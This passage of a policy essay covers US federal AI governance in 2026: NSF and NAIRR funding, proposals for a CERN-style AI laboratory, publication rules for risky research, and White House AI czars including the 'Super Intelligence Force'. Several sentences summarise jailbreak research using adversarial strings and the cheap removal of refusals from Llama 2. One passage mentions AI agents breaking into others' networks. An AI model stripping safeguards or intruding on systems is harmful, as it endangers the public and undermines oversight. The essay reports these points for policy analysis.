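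NAIRR is also not established by law. The CREATE AI Act would change that and add testbeds developed with NIST. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* lists two Republican and two Democratic sponsors in the Senate and wide industry support, but Congress had not passed the bill when NSF announced the centre. A president could end the programme much as Trump revoked the Biden order that launched it, although the pilot survived the revocation.

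The budget is just as unsettled:

| NSF funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total approved by Congress for 2026 | $8.8 billion |
| Total discretionary request for 2027 | $3.96 billion |
| AI spending planned for 2025 | $965 million |
| AI spending requested for 2027 | $655 million |

The 2026 total comes from FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*, and the other figures come from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The administration called AI one of the foundation's two top priorities but proposed cutting its AI funding by about a third. In the same document, it requested $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, more than it requested for AI. Congress had rejected a similar cut to the foundation's total the year before. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reported that Senate appropriators, unlike the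 House, proposed a modest increase for 2027. In late November, AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF's leadership was also in doubt.

NSF would struggle to lead a directed programme or a state laboratory. Its staff mostly choose among proposals from universities, and it lost more than 500 workers in 2025. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects the foundation to be "priced out of" the most powerful computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants academics to stay close enough to the frontier that an idea tested on smaller machines can still move to larger ones. The foundation has some experience running programmes, since it manages the whole American programme in Antarctica through contractors, but no other agency wants that job.

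NSF is more likely to support a national AI effort than to lead it. It contributes to the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads. Obernolte and Trahan's House draft of June 2026 would have had Energy, NIST and NSF set up a shared testbed where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

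### A CERN for AI

Some researchers would rather put open AI research in an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Seifert, in *all sounds good except when you look*, traces CERN from a 1949 proposal by the French physicist Louis de Broglie to an agreement among 11 countries. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Delegates from the member states govern it, and its budget is about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, according to CERN.

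The treaty gives CERN a stability that American science projects lack. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which was under construction in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Four years later the Energy Department and NSF agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's own, smaller collider. The United States still isn't a member of CERN, so Washington could help pay for a similar AI laboratory without controlling it.

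Most of the detailed proposals are European, and they disagree about what to copy. EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) favours a federation of existing centres. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), by Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, calls for a single large site. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promised to replicate CERN's success, but Swissinfo reports that in practice this has meant plans for huge data centres. Science Business's *The European Commission is playing with words* objects that these have little in common with CERN, which is based on a binding treaty.

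The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has thought most about dangerous research results. It proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would study interpretability and reliability, then build the promising ideas into advanced systems. Under CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, the institution would do some of the work itself, and its programme directors would fund the rest outside, as DARPA's do. CFG wants the laboratory to be open where that is responsible and secure where necessary, so it would be less open than CERN.

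Cost is a serious obstacle. Competing with the leading companies by 2026 would probably take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, according to CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. HSBC analysts estimated in 2024 that each would sell for $60,000 to $70,000. At that price, the chips alone would cost $12 billion to $14 billion, about three times the administration's discretionary request for NSF and more than seven times CERN's annual budget.

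Public particle physics laboratories also had no private competitors, so governments that pooled their money gathered most of the field in one place. A public AI laboratory would compete with companies that are already building models, and it would not slow them unless governments also restricted what they could build. It would be more valuable for studying models than for catching up with those companies.

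### What to publish

Research on open models has already exposed faults in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used models with public weights to find strings of odd characters that made a model answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial systems whose weights the researchers had never seen. They warned the companies before publishing, but the paper also gave the method to attackers, who could have found it themselves.

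Releasing model weights is harder to defend on safety grounds. Lermen and colleagues (2023) trained the refusals out of the largest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for less than $200. Llama 2 could do little harm by the standards of 2026, but removing the refusals from an open model as good at hacking as Mythos would give any criminal group an unusually skilled assistant.

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the details. But officials could not find a workable way to give the missing parts only to scientists who needed them, and unclassified records were open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. NIH therefore had no reliable option between publishing the work and trying to have it classified. The board reversed itself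 in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals printed both that year.

An AI science agency would need that middle option from the start. The defaults below are a suggestion and not any agency's policy.

| Material | Main risk of publishing it | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and error rates | Small | Publish |
| Test questions | Developers train models on them | Withhold, and let outside reviewers inspect them |
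| Faults in a model already on sale | Attackers use them before the developer responds | Publish after a fixed delay |
| Research on how models work | Some of it helps rivals to train better models | Publish, with review of the exceptions |
| Weights of the most capable models | Permanent access for anyone | Withhold |

### An open programme beside a closed one

The table implies two programmes. NSF and NIST could fund open research on safety, using smaller models and fully open ones, while the Defense or Energy Department kept the most capable models and the most dangerous results in secure laboratories. Space policy has worked roughly this way since 1958. The open programme could recruit foreign researchers and people who won't do secret work, and scientists anywhere could criticise its methods.

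The open programme's findings might not apply to the models that matter most. A method that detects deception in a small model could fail on a much larger one, and the open programme's researchers would not know. A few of them would therefore need clearances, access to the closed models and the right to publish their conclusions even when the evidence had to stay secret. If the closed programme's managers chose these researchers, they would probably prefer agreeable ones.

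Safety research and capability research also overlap. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as a way to make AI follow human intentions, and it became one of the techniques that turned language models into popular products. Officials in the closed programme could cite such cases to claim control over almost any useful safety result. Congress could require them to justify withholding each paper to an official outside both the open and closed programmes, and allow publication if they missed a set deadline.

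Funding decisions could undo the split less visibly. The closed programme would probably draw on the defence budget, while the open one would compete with other science under a different appropriations subcommittee. The proposed cut to NSF's AI spending suggests that the open programme would shrink first. Congress could link their funding by giving the open programme a fixed share of the closed one's budget, as the genome agencies did for ethics research.

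Even a well-funded open programme would be easy to ignore. *Columbia*'s engineers knew enough to ask for pictures, but managers with a schedule to keep could refuse them. The law would have to require the closed programme's director to answer the open programme's warnings in writing before deploying a model, and someone outside the closed programme would need the power to delay deployment if the answer was inadequate.

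## White House czars and coordinating offices

A president who does not want to choose a lead agency can leave the work where it is and appoint someone to coordinate it. Journalists usually call such a person a czar. The title has no legal meaning and covers both temporary advisers and the heads of offices that Congress created.

A czar can call agencies together, draft a common strategy and tell the president which agencies are causing delays. But a czar cannot spend another agency's money, dismiss its staff or use its legal powers. For example, only the Commerce Department can impose export controls on a model. A coordinator therefore has to persuade agencies or win the president's support in a dispute.

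### What gives a coordinator power

Agencies take a coordinator more seriously if he has a say over their budgets, legal authority to give them orders, access to the president, enough staff to check what they tell him, and the right to settle disputes. The table compares four coordinators with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project directly. The ratings are judgements based on the law and on how the people in these posts fared.

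| Power | Drug czar | Director of National Intelligence | National Cyber Director | Director of the White House science office | General Groves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say over budgets | Some | Some | Little | Little | Full control of his own |
| Authority to give orders | Little | Some | Little | Little | Full within the project |
| Access to the president | Varies | Usually good | Varies | Varies | Mostly through the war secretary |
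| Staff | Small | Over 1,000 | A few dozen | Small, many on loan | Over 100,000 at the peak, mostly contractors |
| Right to settle disputes | Little | Some | Little | Little | Full within the project |

Congress created the drug czar's office in 1988. Its director reviews the agencies' drug budgets and can refuse to certify one as adequate. Barry McCaffrey, a retired general, refused to certify the Pentagon's in 1997 and demanded another $141 million. Directors have seldom used this power, which embarrasses an agency but doesn't move any money. Congress also could not protect the office from an indifferent president. Bill Clinton cut its staff from 146 to 25 in 1993, then let McCaffrey rebuild it three years later.

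The Director of National Intelligence has stronger powers than White House czars, though weaker than the 9/11 Commission wanted. The Defense Department's allies in Congress fought the commission's plan, and the 2004 law that created the post was a compromise. The director puts together the combined intelligence budget, but needs the affected department's consent to move $150 million or more, or 5 percent or more of an agency's funds, out of that agency in a year.

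In 2009 Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence officer in each foreign country. CIA station chiefs had always filled that role, and Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told his staff to disregard the instruction. The White House sided with Panetta. Blair lost his job within a year, partly for other reasons.

The National Cyber Director and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy mostly advise. Both help the White House budget office write yearly memos on spending priorities, which agencies can often satisfy by relabelling existing work. The science office has a budget of about $8 million, so it borrows many of its people from the agencies it coordinates. In his first term, Trump left it without a confirmed director for nearly two years.

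Groves controlled a budget of about $2 billion. When the head of the War Production Board hesitated to give the Manhattan Project top priority for materials, Groves said he would have to advise the president to abandon the project because the board would not cooperate, and he got the priority. The same threat from a czar would work only if the other official believed that the president would back him.

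### Whether czars have worked

Paul Light, who studies government at New York University, told the Wall Street Journal in 2008 that all the czars of the previous 50 years had been failures. Official reviews have been less sweeping but still critical. GAO found in 2019 that the drug czar's office had not issued the national strategy required by law in 2017 or 2018, and that its 2019 strategy left out required elements. In 2008 the inspector general at ODNI reported that many intelligence employees, including senior ones, could not clearly explain what ODNI was for. GAO reviewed the National Cyber Director's strategy more favorably in 2024 but still called for better measures of results and estimates of cost.

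The best example of a successful czar is John Koskinen, whom Clinton appointed in 1998 to prepare for computers that might misread the year 2000. He had a small staff and could not give agencies orders. But every agency wanted its computers to work, nobody could postpone the deadline, and a House subcommittee publicly graded each department's progress. The changeover went smoothly. Countries that spent much less also had few problems, so nobody knows how much credit Koskinen deserves. An AI coordinator would have no fixed deadline, and the agencies disagree about what the danger is.

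Scholars also disagree about why presidents appoint czars. Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos, in *Czars in the White House* (2015), see them as a way to cope with partisan deadlock and a complicated government. Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell, in *The President's Czars* (2012), object that presidents use them to give important work to people the Senate has not confirmed and Congress cannot easily question.

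### David Sacks, in and out of the job

David Sacks became Trump's first AI and crypto czar at the start of Trump's second term, without Senate confirmation. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times and based largely on unnamed sources, describes his status as a special government employee, which let him remain a venture capitalist. The Office of Government Ethics made his firm sell some of its AI holdings, but the firm kept stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, but the Journal did not report that they found anything.

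Sacks did not run an agency, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes him and his colleague Sriram Krishnan as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. In March 2026 he left to co-chair the president's council of outside advisers on science and technology. He kept most of his influence, and in May a call from him reportedly persuaded Trump to cancel the signing of the first AI testing order.

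The call may have changed less than his opponents' anger suggests. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found that the order Trump later signed was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published the day after the cancellation.

In September Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he called a live event run by the podcast Sacks co-hosts, where Sacks was on stage with Jensen Huang of Nvidia. By then Sacks had no formal responsibility for AI policy. His access to Trump was enough to stop a proposal, though he would still have needed lawyers and agencies to write one.

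### The Treasury against the cyber office

Krishnan was also preparing to leave in June 2026, and nobody clearly replaced him and Sacks. Axios described a group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch, an economic aide who shared Sacks's views. Axios's sources said Lutnick had been out of favour until his export controls on Anthropic brought him back.

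Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, came closest to being an official coordinator, but he was quarrelling with Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. These details come from anonymous sources, and a White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together.

Bessent did not oversee model testing directly, but Amazon went to him with concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. The June order had also given his department a leading role in the new testing system. The text in the Federal Register gives Cairncross a mostly supporting role, such as helping the budget office look for grant money for tools that detect flaws. Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave, while the head of CAISI was holding his own technical meetings in Washington.

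A cabinet secretary with a large department, the trust of the banks and influence with the chief of staff had little need for a coordinator. The Journal reported that both men were among the officials who wanted more scrutiny of AI companies, so their quarrel was not mainly about policy. Trump replaced Cairncross in November.

### The regulator that stalled

After the cancelled signing, Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss AI risks and try to change Trump's mind. They brought in people from the NSA, the CIA or the health department, depending on the subject.

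In August and September they came close to creating an industry-funded body to set standards and prevent harm. Demis Hassabis of Google had proposed it, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Many executives liked the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk separately told Trump they did not. They asked who would choose the members and worried that the body would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up, which frustrated some of his staff.

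The objection had some merit, because large companies often benefit from rules they help write. Vice President JD Vance also said that companies begging for regulation seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". The brokers' regulator works partly because federal law requires firms to join such a body and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Trump could not have imposed that requirement by executive order, so the AI version would probably have begun as another voluntary scheme.

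Some of the most senior people in the White House met daily for months, but a few conversations with chief executives outweighed their work. Officials complained to companies that they could not build a consensus while executives kept contacting Trump directly. A czar would have the same trouble unless the president referred those executives to the czar.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said in September that he would name a new czar and create an AI force modelled on the Space Force. Congress created the Space Force in 2019 as an armed service with its own troops and budget. What Trump announced on Truth Social on 4 October 2026 was a committee. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the post, which names four leaders:

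| Leader | Main job | What he brings |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence on foreign AI and influence over the spy agencies' budgets |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | An agency that can act against unfair or deceptive business practices |
| Emil Michael | Defense under secretary for research and engineering | Supervision of the military's AI office and DARPA |
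| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Federal hiring, including the Tech Force |

They report to Trump and Wiles. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and Bessent as members. *Ο Τραμπ διόρισε τον Τζέι Κλέιτον «τσάρο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ΗΠΑ*, To Thema Online's Greek summary of the Journal's reporting, also lists Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Neither article mentions Lutnick or the energy secretary, though the lists may be incomplete.

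Trump's post gave the Force no budget or staff, and the source of its authority has sometimes been unclear. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces that authority to an executive order of 29 September, but the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* does not mention the Force. The order covers only terminology and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence".

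The Force formally adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The Journal described its contents. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Journal, reports that members will review the risks and how companies now report breaches and hacks, then recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing legal authorities. The charter warns against overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Officials told the Journal they would leave most risk management to the industry.

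Clayton has 120 days to report. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement, or mid-February if it began when the members adopted the charter.

Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in technology. On 30 September he rejected a pause in AI development and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms. He promised to promote AI and safety together, as the country had done with aviation. The comparison is awkward because in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress removed promoting the industry from the Federal Aviation Administration's core mission so that the agency could concentrate on safety.

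Clayton sounded tougher two weeks later. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning to AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 17 October Clayton said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the Force was considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk (2026). He cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests. The Force cannot write laws, though, and a reporting requirement would need a legal basis.

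For now, the Force relies on voluntary commitments. In late September, days before Trump announced the Force, six companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December members of the Force agreed on dates with all six. The companies promised to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance. Clayton will be able to say in his report whether the companies met these dates, but he cannot fine a company that missed one.

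### The Justice Department's own task force

The Justice Department has set up a task force with a similar name. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. It absorbed an earlier group that Trump had ordered set up, mainly to challenge state AI laws in court. Two of Blanche's deputies run it, with representatives from the FBI and several other parts of the department. They coordinate criminal and civil cases, propose enforcement priorities, write guidance for prosecutors and act as the department's main contact with Clayton.

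If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it when they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. The memo does not appear to require the task force's approval, according to National Law Review, which still expects the extra step to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. The memo says the process should not cause delay, and prosecutors can skip it in an emergency.

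Blanche has an advantage over Clayton because everyone in his task force works for him. If the FBI and the Antitrust Division disagree, he can decide. Clayton cannot overrule Hegseth or Lutnick without going to Trump.

### A coordinator with an agency of his own

DiMolfetta (2026) observes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the intelligence chief, Clayton, now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The arrangement has advantages because Clayton can read classified evidence about foreign AI and draw on an existing office. The Senate has also confirmed him, so congressional committees can question him more easily than they could question Sacks.

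He may also end up judging the spring proposal for an AI evaluation centre inside his own agency, ODNI. The proposal came from the cyber office, which he has also been chosen to lead for now. Nobody has reported that he wants the centre, and he may recommend against it. But Commerce officials who opposed it in May would now have to make their case to the head of the agency it would enlarge. Michael's position is also difficult, because he led the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic and now helps to lead the government's dealings with all the AI companies.

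American intelligence had a similar arrangement for more than half a century. Until 2005 the director of the CIA was also responsible for coordinating all the other intelligence agencies. The 9/11 Commission concluded that running the CIA, managing the other agencies and advising the president was too much for one person, and that management of the other agencies usually suffered.

The arrangement also affected what the president heard. In 2001 and 2002 CIA analysts argued that aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Energy Department experts, who knew centrifuges better, correctly thought the tubes were for rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that George Tenet, the CIA's director, had not known all the agencies' views until September 2002, so before then he could have given the president only the CIA's. His own staff's opinion reached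 him first, so the Energy Department's could go unheard without his suppressing it.

Congress responded in the 2004 law by barring the Director of National Intelligence from also heading the CIA or any other intelligence agency, but no such rule covers AI. If NSA and CAISI testers disagreed about a model, Clayton would probably hear the NSA's view first because the NSA is one of the agencies he oversees.

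### Is central coordination worth having?

The administration's record in 2026 is a good argument for central coordination. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a security risk while Commerce was approving its models and the NSA was using them. A company whose AI agents had broken into someone else's network might reasonably not know which agency to call. A single point of contact for incident reports, required to pass them to every agency concerned, would help even if the agencies agreed on nothing else.

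A stronger coordinator could also make it harder for the president to hear bad news. In his 1972 paper *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George argued that presidents decide better when they hear rival advisers debate. He wanted a neutral official to make sure the weaker side got a hearing, and warned against giving that official a cause of his own to promote. Overlapping safety reviews are useful because they provide independent judgements, and Trump would lose that benefit if one office merged them into an agreed view before he saw them.

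In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of ODNI, dismissed the two officials who led the National Intelligence Council, weeks after the council had contradicted Trump's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Her office accused them of politicising intelligence. Clayton had nothing to do with the dismissals, but they might well make a tester hesitate to report an unwelcome finding about an American model.

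Another coordinator also means another participant in every decision. By December 2026, companies and agencies had to consider the Force, the Justice Department's task force, the cyber office, the science office, Baasch, and Sacks's advisory council, as well as the departments that hold the legal powers. The Biden administration had a milder version of this problem, with both a National Cyber Director and a deputy national security adviser for cyber policy. If Clayton's report leaves all these posts in place, he will have added another layer to them.

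The Force may not last long. Sacks left after little more than a year. Trump created the Force in a social media post, and he or a later president could end it the same way. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate what technology companies did during the past two years, and the Force's meetings with those companies would be an obvious subject. Career officials at the NSA or Commerce who dislike one of the Force's decisions can delay carrying it out until the Force is gone.

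Congress could make the Force permanent, but the drug czar's office has had a statute since 1988 and still lost most of its staff and failed to issue some required strategies. Clayton would probably achieve more by using his report to ask for a narrower law specifying which incidents AI companies must report, which agency receives the reports and who may see them. Agencies would still have to follow that law after the Force closed.
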